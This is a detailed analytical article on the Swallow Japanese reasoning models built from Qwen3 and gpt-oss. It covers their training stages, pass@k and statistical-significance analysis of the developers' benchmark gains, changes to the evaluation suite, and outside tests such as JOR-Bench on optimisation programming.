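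The gain in competition mathematics during continual pre-training probably came mostly from the reasoning traces in the mixture, not from the Japanese text.

Fine-tuning mainly improved scores on university-level exam questions, science and the easier mathematics tests, MATH-100 and MATH-500. These subjects match the technical part of the fine-tuning data.

Reinforcement learning brought the largest gains on Japanese GPQA, AIME and LiveCodeBench. Although this stage used only mathematics problems, the model overtook Alibaba's own Qwen3 8B on LiveCodeBench. The Swallow LLM team takes these results as evidence that better mathematical reasoning carries over to science and programming. Okazaki suggests that the technical examples in continual pre-training may have prepared the model for this transfer.

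The scores could also have risen because the model learned to end its trace in time and state its answer clearly, which would help in every subject even if its reasoning were no better. Comparing the rates of unfinished traces and unclear answers before and after reinforcement learning would help to show how much of the gain came from this.

The traces also became longer during reinforcement learning. Longer examples led to more failures in the ten-condition study, but longer traces did not have to do so here, because an endless trace normally earns no reward.

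### Why the lead from reinforcement learning shrinks

A model may score higher because it can solve new problems or because it solves familiar ones more reliably. Pass@k helps to distinguish the two. It is the probability that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems in a test. If each response has a probability p of being correct and the responses are independent, then for one problem

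pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice p is unknown, so developers usually generate n responses, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k responses includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, there are 1,820 possible sets of four responses, and 495 of these sets contain only wrong responses. Pass@4 is then 1 − 495/1,820, or about 0.73.

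Okazaki compared the fine-tuned and reinforcement-learned versions of Qwen3 Swallow 8B in this way. The reinforcement-learned model was clearly ahead at k = 1, but its lead shrank as k grew.

A hypothetical test of ten problems shows why. The fine-tuned model has an 80% chance of solving each of four problems and a 20% chance of solving each of three others. Reinforcement learning raises these chances to 95% and 50%. Neither model can solve the last three problems.

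| Responses per problem (k) | Fine-tuned model | After reinforcement learning | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0% | 53.0% | 15.0 |
| 4 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 10.5 |
| 16 | 69.2% | 70.0% | 0.8 |
| 64 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.0 |

If the fine-tuned model gets a problem right 20% of the time, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁶) of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so the other model has little room to do better. Both models stop at 70% because neither can solve the remaining three problems.

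Okazaki concludes that reinforcement learning makes correct answers more likely but does not enable a model to solve problems it previously could not. This is plausible because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its responses are wrong.

However, the result does not prove that the model learned nothing new. If the fine-tuned model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, its pass@64 on that problem is only 6%. Raising the success rate to 50% would make a great difference to users, and "greater reliability" would understate the change. Such problems would keep the two curves apart at k = 64, so a shrinking lead suggests that they were not the main source of the gain.

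Most users ask a question once, so pass@1 reflects what they get. Pass@k for larger k is useful only if something, such as a set of tests for a program, can pick out the correct response. Users without such a check benefit from the improvement from reinforcement learning, even if both models could reach the same answers with enough attempts.

### Does the language of the problems matter in reinforcement learning?

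The ten-condition study found little benefit in writing technical examples in Japanese, but it covered only fine-tuning. In *Construction of a Japanese Problem-Solution Dataset for Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Katayama and colleagues tested whether Japanese problems helped in reinforcement learning. They trained the fine-tuned version of Qwen3 Swallow 8B on the same problems in either Japanese or English.

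The problems came from s1, a public collection of 59,029 English questions. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b produce eight Japanese translations of each one and kept the best, using an automatic method that deducts points for errors, such as 25 for a missing instruction and 5 for an unnatural sentence. After they discarded proofs, poor translations and questions without an answer that a program could check, 43,351 problems remained in each language.

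Ota and colleagues report that training on the Japanese problems raised the score on Japanese MATH-100 by 6.0 points and on Japanese GPQA by 3.2. Training on the English problems brought only limited gains on these tests. On JHumanEval, the language of the training problems made almost no difference, perhaps because programming depends more on the code than on the language of the question.

The researchers conclude that English problems alone may not be enough for a Japanese model. This seems to conflict with the ten-condition study, but the evidence on both sides is weak. A gain of 6.0 points on MATH-100 is about six problems. The 3.2-point difference on Japanese GPQA is the same size as the one between conditions 1 and 2, which Mizuki and colleagues treated as no real change.

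The two findings could also both be correct. Fine-tuning may teach reasoning that works in either language, while reinforcement learning gives the model practice at reading Japanese problems and writing answers that a program can recognise. Either way, the released models might have gained more in Japanese if the team had included Japanese problems in the last training stage.

### How far the results apply to larger models

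The experiments on chats are the most likely to apply to other model sizes, because having more parameters wouldn't stop a model from learning the link between Japanese prompts and missing traces in the data. But the size of the effect and the failure rates could be quite different. A stronger model may finish its traces more reliably, or it may need fewer examples to learn unwanted behavior.

The stage comparison is harder to extend to the other models because Qwen3 Swallow 32B and both GPT-OSS Swallow models could already reason before continual pre-training. A gain on AIME at that stage would mean something different for them. The 8B model also received almost twice as many fine-tuning examples as the others, so its gain from fine-tuning may not be typical.

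Tests by outsiders give a further reason for caution. *JOR-Bench* (2026), a set of planning and optimisation problems, reports that Qwen3 Swallow scored lower on average than Alibaba's Qwen3 at both 8B and 32B. Switching from English to Japanese narrowed the gap at 32B but widened it at 8B.

The Swallow Project lists all three stages of the larger Qwen3 Swallow models as evaluated, but its written analysis covers only the 8B model.

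## The developers' benchmark results

On the Swallow team's own tests, all five finished models score higher on knowledge of Japan than the original models from Alibaba and OpenAI. Both GPT-OSS Swallow models also solve more competition mathematics problems. Many of the other published gains are small enough to be due to chance, and two of the Qwen3 Swallow models score lower in English than Alibaba's versions.

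### The tests and how the team scored them

The team tested every model with swallow-evaluation-instruct, software it wrote in 2025 for post-trained models. Unlike the team's older software, it puts no worked examples in the prompt and lets the model reason freely, according to the Swallow Project's *Swallow LLM Leaderboard v2*. It then removes the reasoning trace and scores only the final answer. Okazaki gives the output limit as 32,000 tokens.

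Thirteen tests count towards the average scores. The number of questions in each test comes from Mizuki and colleagues, who used the same software for their ten-condition study.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Japanese** | | | |
| JamC-QA | Knowledge of Japan | 2,309 | Share correct |
| WMT20, English to Japanese | News translation | 1,000 | BLEU |
| WMT20, Japanese to English | News translation | 993 | BLEU |
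| MMLU-ProX | University subjects | 11,759 | Share correct |
| GPQA in Japanese | Graduate-level science | 448 | Share correct |
| MATH-100 | Competition mathematics | 99 | Share correct |
| JHumanEval | Short Python programs | 164 | Pass@1 over ten attempts |
| **English** | | | |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest next event | 10,042 | Share correct |
| MMLU-Pro | University subjects | 12,032 | Share correct |
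| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 198 | Share correct |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | Share correct |
| AIME 2024–25 | Harder competition mathematics | 60 | Share correct |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 342 | Pass@1 over ten attempts |

For most tests, the model answered each question once at temperature 0. For the two programming tests, it instead generated ten programs per problem so that the pass rate could be estimated. In mathematics, a library called Math-Verify compared the model's final expression with the correct one algebraically.

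BLEU measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, so a good translation that is worded differently scores low. In the team's 8B experiments, no BLEU score exceeded 0.24. BLEU makes up two sevenths of the Japanese average, which is why even strong models average only about 0.6. The August 2025 average had no translation tests, so its scores, such as 0.891 for GPT-5 and 0.823 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, can't be compared with the 2026 ones.

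The averages exclude two other tests. Japanese MT-Bench, the set of 80 conversations graded by GPT-4o, has its own column on the leaderboard. M-IFEval-Ja measures whether a model follows instructions such as writing only in hiragana, one of the Japanese syllabaries.

### Average scores

The table combines figures from Swallow LLM's release pages for GPT-OSS Swallow and Qwen3 Swallow. The last two columns compare each model's average with that of the finished model from Alibaba or OpenAI. The text of the release pages gives only which average is higher, as the Alibaba and OpenAI averages appear in charts.

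| Model | Japanese | English | Japanese MT-Bench | Japanese vs original | English vs original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 0.557 | 0.694 | 0.844 | Higher | Lower |
| Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | 0.591 | 0.732 | 0.889 | Probably higher | Lower |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | 0.609 | 0.792 | 0.894 | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | 0.606 | 0.788 | 0.872 | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | 0.642 | 0.804 | 0.916 | Higher | Higher |

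The Swallow 30B-A3B model's gains over Alibaba's on three Japanese tests add 2.1 points to its average, so it could trail overall only if it scored much lower on the other four. Swallow LLM does not explicitly say that its model is better in Japanese.

The two models with lower English averages started from base checkpoints. The other three started from finished reasoning models, and their English averages rose. A more likely explanation than forgetting is that Alibaba's own post-training gets more out of the base checkpoints in English than the Swallow team's does. Qwen3 Swallow 32B trained on the same amount of text in the same proportions as the 30B-A3B, and its English did not suffer, which also suggests that forgetting is not the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because the 32B is a dense model and the 30B-A3B is not. Swallow LLM says that its continual pre-training recipe may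 have room for improvement.

GPT-OSS Swallow 20B does almost as well as Qwen3 Swallow 32B in both languages, although it uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, about a ninth as many. It also beats Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B, which needs about the same computation per token. Among Swallow models, the starting model seems to matter more than the size.

### Which gains are larger than chance

Even at temperature 0, a score depends on luck, because another set of equally hard questions would have given a different result. If two models each have a probability p of answering a question correctly, and a test has n questions, then the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about

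1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is widest at p = 0.5. For JamC-QA this gives 1.96 × √(0.5/2,309) = 0.029, or 2.9 points. The table uses the same calculation for the changes that Swallow LLM reports and shows each change as a number of questions.

| Test | Model | Change in points | Change in questions | Widest margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JamC-QA | GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | +13.0 | +300 | ±2.9 |
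| JamC-QA | GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | +11.4 | +263 | ±2.9 |
| JamC-QA | Qwen3 Swallow 8B | +4.6 | +106 | ±2.9 |
| JamC-QA | Qwen3 Swallow 32B | +3.9 | +90 | ±2.9 |
| JamC-QA | Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | +3.6 | +83 | ±2.9 |
| Japanese GPQA | GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | +4.2 | +19 | ±6.5 |
| Japanese GPQA | Qwen3 Swallow 8B | +3.8 | +17 | ±6.5 |
| Japanese GPQA | Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | +3.8 | +17 | ±6.5 |
| Japanese GPQA | Qwen3 Swallow 32B | +3.6 | +16 | ±6.5 |
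| AIME | GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | +23.3 | +14 | ±17.9 |
| AIME | GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | +15.0 | +9 | ±17.9 |
| English GPQA | GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | −8.6 | −17 | ±9.8 |

All five gains on JamC-QA exceed the margin of error, as does the 20B model's gain on AIME. The other changes fall within it, but this method is too cautious because it treats the two models in each comparison as if they had taken separate tests. They answered the same questions, and many of those questions were probably hard for both.

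A sharper method counts only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. If the Swallow model alone solved b of them and the original alone solved c, the difference is clear when

|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c)

On AIME, the 120B Swallow model solved nine more problems than gpt-oss-120b (b − c = 9). If it solved ten that gpt-oss-120b missed and missed one that gpt-oss-120b solved, the threshold is 6.5 and the gain exceeds it. If those counts were 16 and 7, the threshold would be 9.4 and the gain would fall short. Swallow LLM does not report the counts. The first case seems more likely for two such closely related models, so the gain is probably real.

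By the same calculation, the loss on English GPQA is clear if the two models differ on no more than 75 of the 198 questions (38%), which is quite likely. The 20B model's gain on Japanese GPQA has a stricter threshold and is clear only if the models differ on at most 93 of the 448 questions (21%). Swallow LLM takes this 4.2-point rise as a sign of better reasoning, but the rise alone is weak evidence.

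All five models improved on Japanese GPQA, which is more convincing than any one model's gain. If the training had no effect and each model were independently as likely to rise as fall, all five would improve about once in 32 times. The actual chance is higher because the models all answered the same questions, and questions that happened to suit one Swallow model may have suited the others.

The averages are uncertain too. Assuming typical scores on each test, a gap between two models is clear by the first method only if their averages differ by nearly two points in Japanese or about three in English. The 0.3-point gap in Japanese between Qwen3 Swallow 32B and GPT-OSS Swallow 20B is too small to separate them. GPT-OSS Swallow 120B's lead over Qwen3 Swallow 32B is clear in Japanese (3.3 points) but not in English (1.2 points).

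AIME's 60 problems count as much toward the English average as MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, so one AIME problem counts as much as about 200 MMLU-Pro questions. The 14 additional AIME problems that GPT-OSS Swallow 20B solved raise its English average by 3.9 points. On the other English tests, some of its scores rose and others fell slightly.

### Knowledge of Japan and translation

The gain on JamC-QA was about three times as large for the GPT-OSS Swallow models as for the Qwen3 Swallow models. One possible reason is that GPT-OSS Swallow was trained on twice as much text. Another is that gpt-oss had more room to improve. In the leaderboard's tests of August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.635 on JEMHopQA, another test of knowledge in Japanese, while Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B, an older model that could not reason at length, scored 0.658. The kind of starting model does not explain the difference, because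 Qwen3 Swallow 32B, like the GPT-OSS Swallow models, started from a finished reasoning model but gained only 3.9 points.

English-to-Japanese translation scores rose by 7.3 points in the 30B-A3B model and 2.6 in the 32B. The margin of error for BLEU on 1,000 sentences is usually around a point, so both gains are probably real. The larger gain may be due as much to a weakness in Alibaba's 30B-A3B as to the Swallow training. Every kind of fine-tuning lowered translation scores in the ten-condition study, and Alibaba's post-training may have had the same effect on that model. Japanese-to-English translation was the only Japanese test on which the 32B did not beat its original, trailing it by 0.1 points.

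Further training on Japanese had less room to improve scores in science and mathematics. The Swallow Project found in 2025 that the strongest models did about equally well on the Japanese and English versions of these tests. A model like gpt-oss-120b could therefore already use most of its technical ability in Japanese. GPT-OSS Swallow 120B solved one problem fewer than gpt-oss-120b on MATH-100, and GPT-OSS Swallow 20B scored slightly lower than gpt-oss-20b on JHumanEval. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

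### The drop in English science

The 8.6-point fall on English GPQA is the largest loss Swallow LLM reports for any of the models. The team has not found the cause but suggests that always choosing the most likely token may have contributed.

The same model improved on the Japanese version of the test, which makes a loss of scientific knowledge less likely. The Japanese version translates a full set of 448 questions, and the English test uses the 198 of them that are hardest to guess. If the model had forgotten the science, its Japanese score should have fallen too, unless gains on the other 250 questions hid the loss. A problem with how it reasons or finishes its answers in English would fit the results better. Counting unfinished traces in both languages would be a simple check.

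### Temperature 0 and reasoning effort

The February scores were measured at temperature 0, where endless repetition is more likely than at the recommended 0.6. The Swallow model's gain on AIME would be smaller at the recommended setting if the original gpt-oss repeated itself more often in these tests, but if GPT-OSS Swallow did so more often, the published scores would understate its ability.

The team has since measured the models with sampling. The model card for the 4-bit version of GPT-OSS Swallow 120B, which FriendliAI reproduces, gives results at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

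Reasoning effort matters more for the AIME result. The team ran gpt-oss only at medium effort because it sometimes stopped generating too early at high effort. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis lists the scores by effort level, taken from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| gpt-oss-120b, without tools | Medium effort | High effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.4% | 95.8% | +15.4 |
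| AIME 2025 | 80.0% | 92.5% | +12.5 |
| GPQA | 73.1% | 80.1% | +7.0 |

Switching gpt-oss-120b to high effort raised its score by 14 points on average over the two years of AIME, almost as much as the 15.0 points that GPT-OSS Swallow 120B gained from three stages of training. The switch requires changing only one line of the system message.

High effort takes more compute because the reasoning traces are longer, and reinforcement learning may have lengthened GPT-OSS Swallow's traces too. Swallow LLM has not published a comparison of the model's average answer length with that of gpt-oss at medium effort, so readers cannot tell whether the model reasons better or just for longer. Longer reasoning is less likely to explain the JamC-QA gains, because they depend mainly on knowledge.

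### A test suite run by the developers

The Swallow team built the models, chose the tests and ran them. There are good reasons to trust the evaluation software itself, since its code is public and the team reports using it to reproduce DeepSeek's published scores for R1 on four mathematics, science and programming tests, as well as official scores for Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

The choice of tests is harder to judge. According to the Swallow Project, JamC-QA replaced JEMHopQA in the suite in October 2025, and the two translation tests joined on 20 February 2026, the day of the release. These three tests now make up three sevenths of the Japanese average and cover the abilities that training on Japanese text is most likely to improve. The team had tested its earlier models on translation since 2023, so adding the translation tests resumed an earlier practice, but it also raised the Swallow models'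 position relative to rivals that are strong mainly in mathematics and programming.

M-IFEval-Ja had been left out of the average since 2025, before any of these models existed. Its exclusion probably raised their average scores, because in the ten-condition study, scores on this test fell after every kind of fine-tuning, from 0.563 to between 0.341 and 0.544.

The team also used these tests while deciding how to train its models. The ten-condition study compared training recipes on the same questions, and Swallow LLM says it chose its fine-tuning data after extensive experimentation. Choosing the training setup that scores best on a test slightly inflates the final score, even if the training data contains no test questions. Alibaba and OpenAI presumably used AIME and GPQA in the same way, but are less likely to have used JamC-QA.

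The training data may also have included test questions. The AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 were on the web before the team assembled its data, and the release pages don't mention any search for them in the 2026 training sets. The original models may have been trained on them too, which would limit the effect on the comparison.

### Were the models the best for their size?

Swallow LLM states that in February 2026 every model except the 30B-A3B had the highest Japanese average of any open model of the same size or smaller. It states that the 20B, 32B and 120B also had the highest English average by the same comparison.

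The claims hold for the models the team tested. The team compared the 8B model with Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think from the Allen Institute for AI, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the last non-reasoning Swallow 8B. In English, it beat Olmo and the distilled Llama model but not Qwen3. Comparisons for the 20B model included Qwen3-14B and the larger Gemma 3 27B. The team compared the 120B model with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a commercial model that Swallow LLM describes as comparable in performance.

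The February list lacked two important rivals at 32B and below. The team had not yet tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, which was only four days old. The list also omitted Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, Alibaba's July 2025 update of its 30B-A3B. The team compared its own 30B-A3B only with Alibaba's original version from April 2025, so its gains over "Qwen3" are relative to a model that Alibaba had already replaced.

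### Other Japanese reasoning models built on Qwen

Three Japanese companies had adapted Alibaba's 32B models before the Swallow team did. All three started from Qwen2.5, the generation before Qwen3, and trained it further on Japanese text. They then added reasoning in different ways.

| Model | Company | Continual pre-training | Source of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ Bakeneko 32B | rinna | 18 billion tokens | Chat vector from QwQ |
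| ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese | ABEJA | 100 billion tokens | Chat vector from QwQ |
| ELYZA-Thinking-1.0-Qwen-32B | ELYZA | Yes, amount not given | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | – | 210 billion tokens | Starting model, reasoning traces and reinforcement learning |

QwQ is Alibaba's reasoning model from the Qwen2.5 generation. Both rinna and ABEJA transferred its reasoning with a chat vector, the weight-difference method that the Swallow team had applied to Llama 3.

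Qwen3 Swallow 32B had the highest average of the four and no obvious weak subject. Some of its lead must come from its newer starting model, but how much is unclear from this comparison. QwQ Bakeneko did particularly well on JamC-QA, although rinna had trained it on less than a tenth as much text as was used for the Swallow model. Adaptation with far less text can evidently produce a model that can both reason and answer many questions about Japan. However, rinna's method relies on a chat vector, which works only if someone has already published a reasoning model from the same family.

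Olmo 3 32B Think, whose developers did not target Japanese, was weaker on JamC-QA and on translation into Japanese but did relatively well on Japanese mathematics and programming. This agrees with the finding from the 8B experiments that reasoning learned in English carries over to Japanese while knowledge of Japan does not.

ELYZA's model scored well in mathematics and science but poorly on JHumanEval, which contradicted results ELYZA had published. The Swallow team examined the outputs and found two formatting faults. The model sometimes left no space or new line between the three quotation marks that close a code block and the text that followed. It also wrote the marker that ends a reasoning trace more than once. The evaluation program could not handle either fault, so it may have marked working programs as wrong.

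The team disclosed this problem but kept the score. Developers who run their own tests have an advantage, because if their model fails for such a reason, they can correct its training or the software before publishing, while an outside model keeps whatever score the program gives it.

### Conversation scores near the ceiling

GPT-OSS Swallow 120B scored 0.916 on Japanese MT-Bench, tying Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct for the highest score the team had recorded. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.906 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.897. Swallow LLM and Okazaki both say the test does not separate the best models well, and Swallow LLM does not conclude that its model converses better than Google's or OpenAI's. This problem had already appeared in August 2025, when the much smaller gpt-oss-20b outscored GPT-5.

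Part of the problem was the judge, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is weaker than many of the models it was grading, so it could miss their mistakes. The Swallow Project replaced it with GPT-5.2 in May 2026, with the stated aim of more accurately scoring made-up facts, wrong answers, ignored instructions and conversations that drift off the subject. The February scores show that the Swallow models write fluent and helpful-looking Japanese, but are a poor measure of how often the content is right.

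### The leaderboard since February

The Swallow Project revised the suite on 8 May 2026 and addressed several of the weaknesses above. The suite now runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and averages GPQA and AIME scores over four attempts.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck on the score. Suppose a model always solves 30 of the 60 AIME problems and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. Its expected score is 75%, but a single run typically lands 4.6 points above or below that. Averaging four runs halves the error to 2.3 points, but it doesn't solve the more basic problem that there are only 60 questions.

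The project also replaced MATH-100, on which many models scored close to full marks, with the two hardest levels of PolyMath's Japanese questions. M-IFEval-Ja now counts towards the Japanese average, and a similar test, IFBench, counts towards the English one. The project now uses only the newest LiveCodeBench problems. Because of these changes, the February averages can't be compared with current ones.

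The revised leaderboard includes newer rivals for every Swallow model.

| Swallow model | Newer models of similar size, with 2026 release dates |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 Japanese (17 Feb), Qwen3.5 9B (2 Mar), Gemma 4 E4B (2 Apr), LLM-jp-4 8B (3 Apr) |
| Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (16 Feb), Gemma 4 26B-A4B (2 Apr), LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (3 Apr) |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | Qwen3.5 27B (16 Feb), Gemma 4 31B (2 Apr) |
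| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B (2 Apr) |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | Qwen3.5 122B-A10B (16 Feb), Nemotron 3 Super 120B-A12B (12 Mar) |

The leaderboard presents its scores as interactive charts, and the Swallow Project does not seem to have published a written ranking of its models against these newcomers. It also has not repeated its claim of best performance for size, which applied only to February. It is therefore unclear whether the Swallow models still lead any size class. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are the most obvious competitors, since they come from companies with far larger budgets and are a generation newer than the models that Swallow started from or competed with.

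The Swallow models can be compared indirectly with LLM-jp-4, which Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained from scratch on about 11.7 trillion tokens. That is 28 times as many as GPT-OSS Swallow's continual pre-training used and 56 times as many as Qwen3 Swallow's. In a project summary for ABCI, the institute reports that its two models averaged about the same as Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on its own general test suite. The Swallow versions of those two models beat the originals in Japanese on the Swallow suite, so they may well be level with LLM-jp-4 or ahead of it. But the two suites contain different tests, and the institute did not include a Swallow model in its comparison.

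On the institute's version of Japanese MT-Bench, LLM-jp-4 8B scored 7.54 out of 10 and LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B scored 7.82, both higher than the original gpt-oss-20b (7.33) and Qwen3-8B (7.14). These scores are much lower than the Swallow team's, which suggests a stricter judge or different settings, and scores can't be converted between the two scales.

Outsiders can run the Swallow suite. Third Intelligence used a slightly modified copy to compare its *llm-jp-4-kappa-32b-a3b-v0.1*, which is derived from LLM-jp-4, with LLM-jp-4 itself, gpt-oss-20b, an Nvidia model and the updated Qwen3-30B-A3B that the Swallow team had left out. It did not test a Swallow model either. It warns that some rivals ran on outside servers, which may have used compressed versions that score lower. By August 2026, LLM-jp, the research community behind LLM-jp-4, had listed a newer generation, LLM-jp-4.1, with a new 33B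 model alongside the 8B and 32B-A3B.

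## Tests by outside researchers

Researchers outside the Swallow project tested at least one of the 2026 models in five studies published between June and October 2026. None tested GPT-OSS Swallow 120B or Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B. In one study, Swallow training nearly halved a model's errors in reading Japanese characters. In another, Qwen3 Swallow did far worse than Alibaba's Qwen3 at writing optimisation programs, which is hard to reconcile with the official scores.

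### Writing programs that solve optimisation problems

Operations research uses mathematics to plan things such as work shifts, deliveries and factory output. Yuu Jinnai of the Japanese internet company CyberAgent built *JOR-Bench* from 1,319 such problems in five English collections. Jinnai had gpt-oss-120b translate them into Japanese and then corrected the translations. A model being tested must write a Python program that solves each problem with OR-Tools, an open-source optimisation library. The evaluation software runs the program for up to 300 seconds and compares its output with the expected number.

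In one problem, an accounting firm needs 500 hours of work and has a budget of $15,000. A full-time worker does 8 hours per shift for $300, and a part-time worker does 4 hours for $100. The firm wants to use as few workers as possible. With F full-time and P part-time workers, the program has to

minimise F + P, subject to 8F + 4P ≥ 500 and 300F + 100P ≤ 15,000

The question asks how many of each type of worker the firm should schedule. The solution is F = 25 and P = 75, which provides exactly 500 hours and uses the whole budget. The answer key contains only the total, 100, so a program that correctly prints 25 and 75 gets no credit.

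The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, first in English and then in Japanese. The sizes of the last two sets are estimates based on the paper's error counts.

| Set | Problems | Qwen3 8B | Swallow 8B | Qwen3 32B | Swallow 32B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 100 | 35.0 / 48.5 | 27.0 / 23.2 | 53.0 / 55.6 | 48.0 / 50.5 | 81.0 / 81.8 |
| MAMO | 203 | 38.9 / 34.5 | 12.3 / 10.5 | 50.2 / 50.0 | 28.6 / 37.5 | 74.9 / 73.5 |
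| NL4OPT | 245 | 76.7 / 78.4 | 45.7 / 46.5 | 80.0 / 70.6 | 43.3 / 42.9 | 17.6 / 21.2 |
| OptiBench | about 600 | 57.9 / 62.0 | 33.1 / 31.7 | 61.8 / 58.8 | 40.7 / 41.7 | 42.0 / 46.4 |
| OptMATH | about 170 | 10.4 / 13.3 | 7.3 / 7.2 | 25.9 / 19.5 | 42.0 / 45.1 | 73.2 / 71.7 |

At 8B, Swallow trails Qwen3 by an average of 18.7 points in English and 23.5 in Japanese. At 32B, the gaps are 13.7 and 7.4 points. These averages give each problem set equal weight. If every problem counted equally, the gaps would widen to about 22 points in English and 26 in Japanese at 8B, and to about 18 and 12 at 32B, because OptMATH, the only set on which a Swallow model leads, is small.

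OptMATH contains the hardest problems, such as scheduling aircraft landings. Swallow 32B leads Qwen3 32B on this test by 16.1 points in English and 25.6 in Japanese, and both leads exceed the margin of error of about 11 points. But on NL4OPT, where most problems have only two or three variables, it trails by 36.7 points in English and 27.7 in Japanese. A general lack of skill would not explain why Swallow trails on the easier test while leading on the hardest one.

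### Ability or format?

gpt-oss-120b lost most of its marks on NL4OPT because of the scoring rule. In 78% of its failures there, the program printed the values of the variables instead of the objective value, which is the quantity to be minimised or maximised. In a problem about rescuing ducks from an oil spill, for example, the variables were 12 boat trips and 23 canoe trips, but the answer key had the total time, 1,160 minutes. If all such values were right, gpt-oss-120b would have solved about 82% of the English problems instead of 17.6%. Jinnai writes that the prompt explicitly specifies the objective value, but the wording in the appendix is only "the final numerical value or answer".

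Qwen3 Swallow learned from gpt-oss-120b's responses and may have picked up the same habit. Both Swallow sizes scored far below Qwen3 on NL4OPT and OptiBench, the two sets on which gpt-oss-120b also trailed Qwen3. *JOR-Bench* does not break down the Swallow models' errors on these sets, so this explanation is a guess. It would not explain the gap on MAMO, where gpt-oss-120b did much better than Qwen3.

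The MAMO breakdown at 8B again shows percentages for English and Japanese. The last row is the remainder after the other three.

| Outcome on MAMO | Qwen3 8B | Swallow 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.9 / 34.5 | 12.3 / 10.5 |
| No code block in the response | 20.7 / 23.0 | 37.9 / 47.5 |
| Call to an outdated part of OR-Tools | 31.0 / 30.5 | 18.7 / 14.0 |
| Other errors | 9.4 / 12.0 | 31.1 / 28.0 |

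Swallow 8B often returned no code block, but this accounts for only a small part of the gap. In English, about 20% of the programs it wrote were correct, compared with 49% for Qwen3. If Swallow had written programs as often as Qwen3 while still getting 20% of them right, it would have scored about 16%, and the gap would have shrunk from 26.6 points to 23. In Japanese, the gap would have shrunk from 24 points to 19.

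Calls to outdated parts of the library hurt Qwen3 more than Swallow. With those programs also excluded, 81% of Qwen3's remaining English programs were correct, compared with 28% of Swallow's. Swallow's other errors could include badly formulated problems, crashes, or correct solutions printed in the wrong form. Only bad formulations would show that Swallow is worse at operations research.

The token limit may also have affected the scores. The appendix to *JOR-Bench* lists the prompt and software versions but not a token limit or sampling settings. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, from the same month, Jinnai generally allowed 4,096 output tokens at a temperature of 0.8. If *JOR-Bench* used the same limit, a model would have had to fit its reasoning trace, an explanation and the program into a sixth of the tokens that the Swallow team allowed during reinforcement learning,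 and many responses would have ended before the code began.

Jinnai derived CAT-Thinking from Swallow 8B and trained it to stay within about 4,096 tokens. It solved 85.2% of the English MAMO problems, but its training seems to have included OR-Tools problems.

Code blocks were missing more often in Japanese, which Jinnai attributes to weaker instruction-following in that language. A tight token limit could also cause this, because the prompt requires an explanation before the code, and the explanation may take more tokens in Japanese. But a tight limit should lower scores most on the hardest problems, where Swallow 32B did best relative to Qwen3. The limit could explain the 32B results only if Qwen3's traces grew even longer than Swallow's on those problems.

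The choice of library had a still larger effect. Jinnai repeated the MAMO test with two other Python libraries, PuLP and Pyomo.

| Model | OR-Tools | PuLP | Pyomo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 38.9 / 34.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 3.9 |
| Swallow 8B | 12.3 / 10.5 | 13.8 / 11.8 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.2 / 50.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 2.5 |
| Swallow 32B | 28.6 / 37.5 | 31.5 / 27.1 | 12.3 / 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.9 / 73.5 | 70.4 / 73.9 | 64.5 / 59.1 |

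Qwen3 32B's score fell from 50% to 2% when it switched to PuLP. The mathematics of a problem is the same in every library, so the drop must come from how the model uses PuLP or prints the result, not from a lost ability to formulate problems. For instance, PuLP's default solver prints a log unless the programmer turns this off, and the log could spoil an otherwise correct output. Swallow's scores hardly changed at 8B, and at 32B Swallow went from trailing Qwen3 to leading it by 25 points or more. Jinnai ran the other four sets only with OR-Tools, so their rankings might also change with another library.

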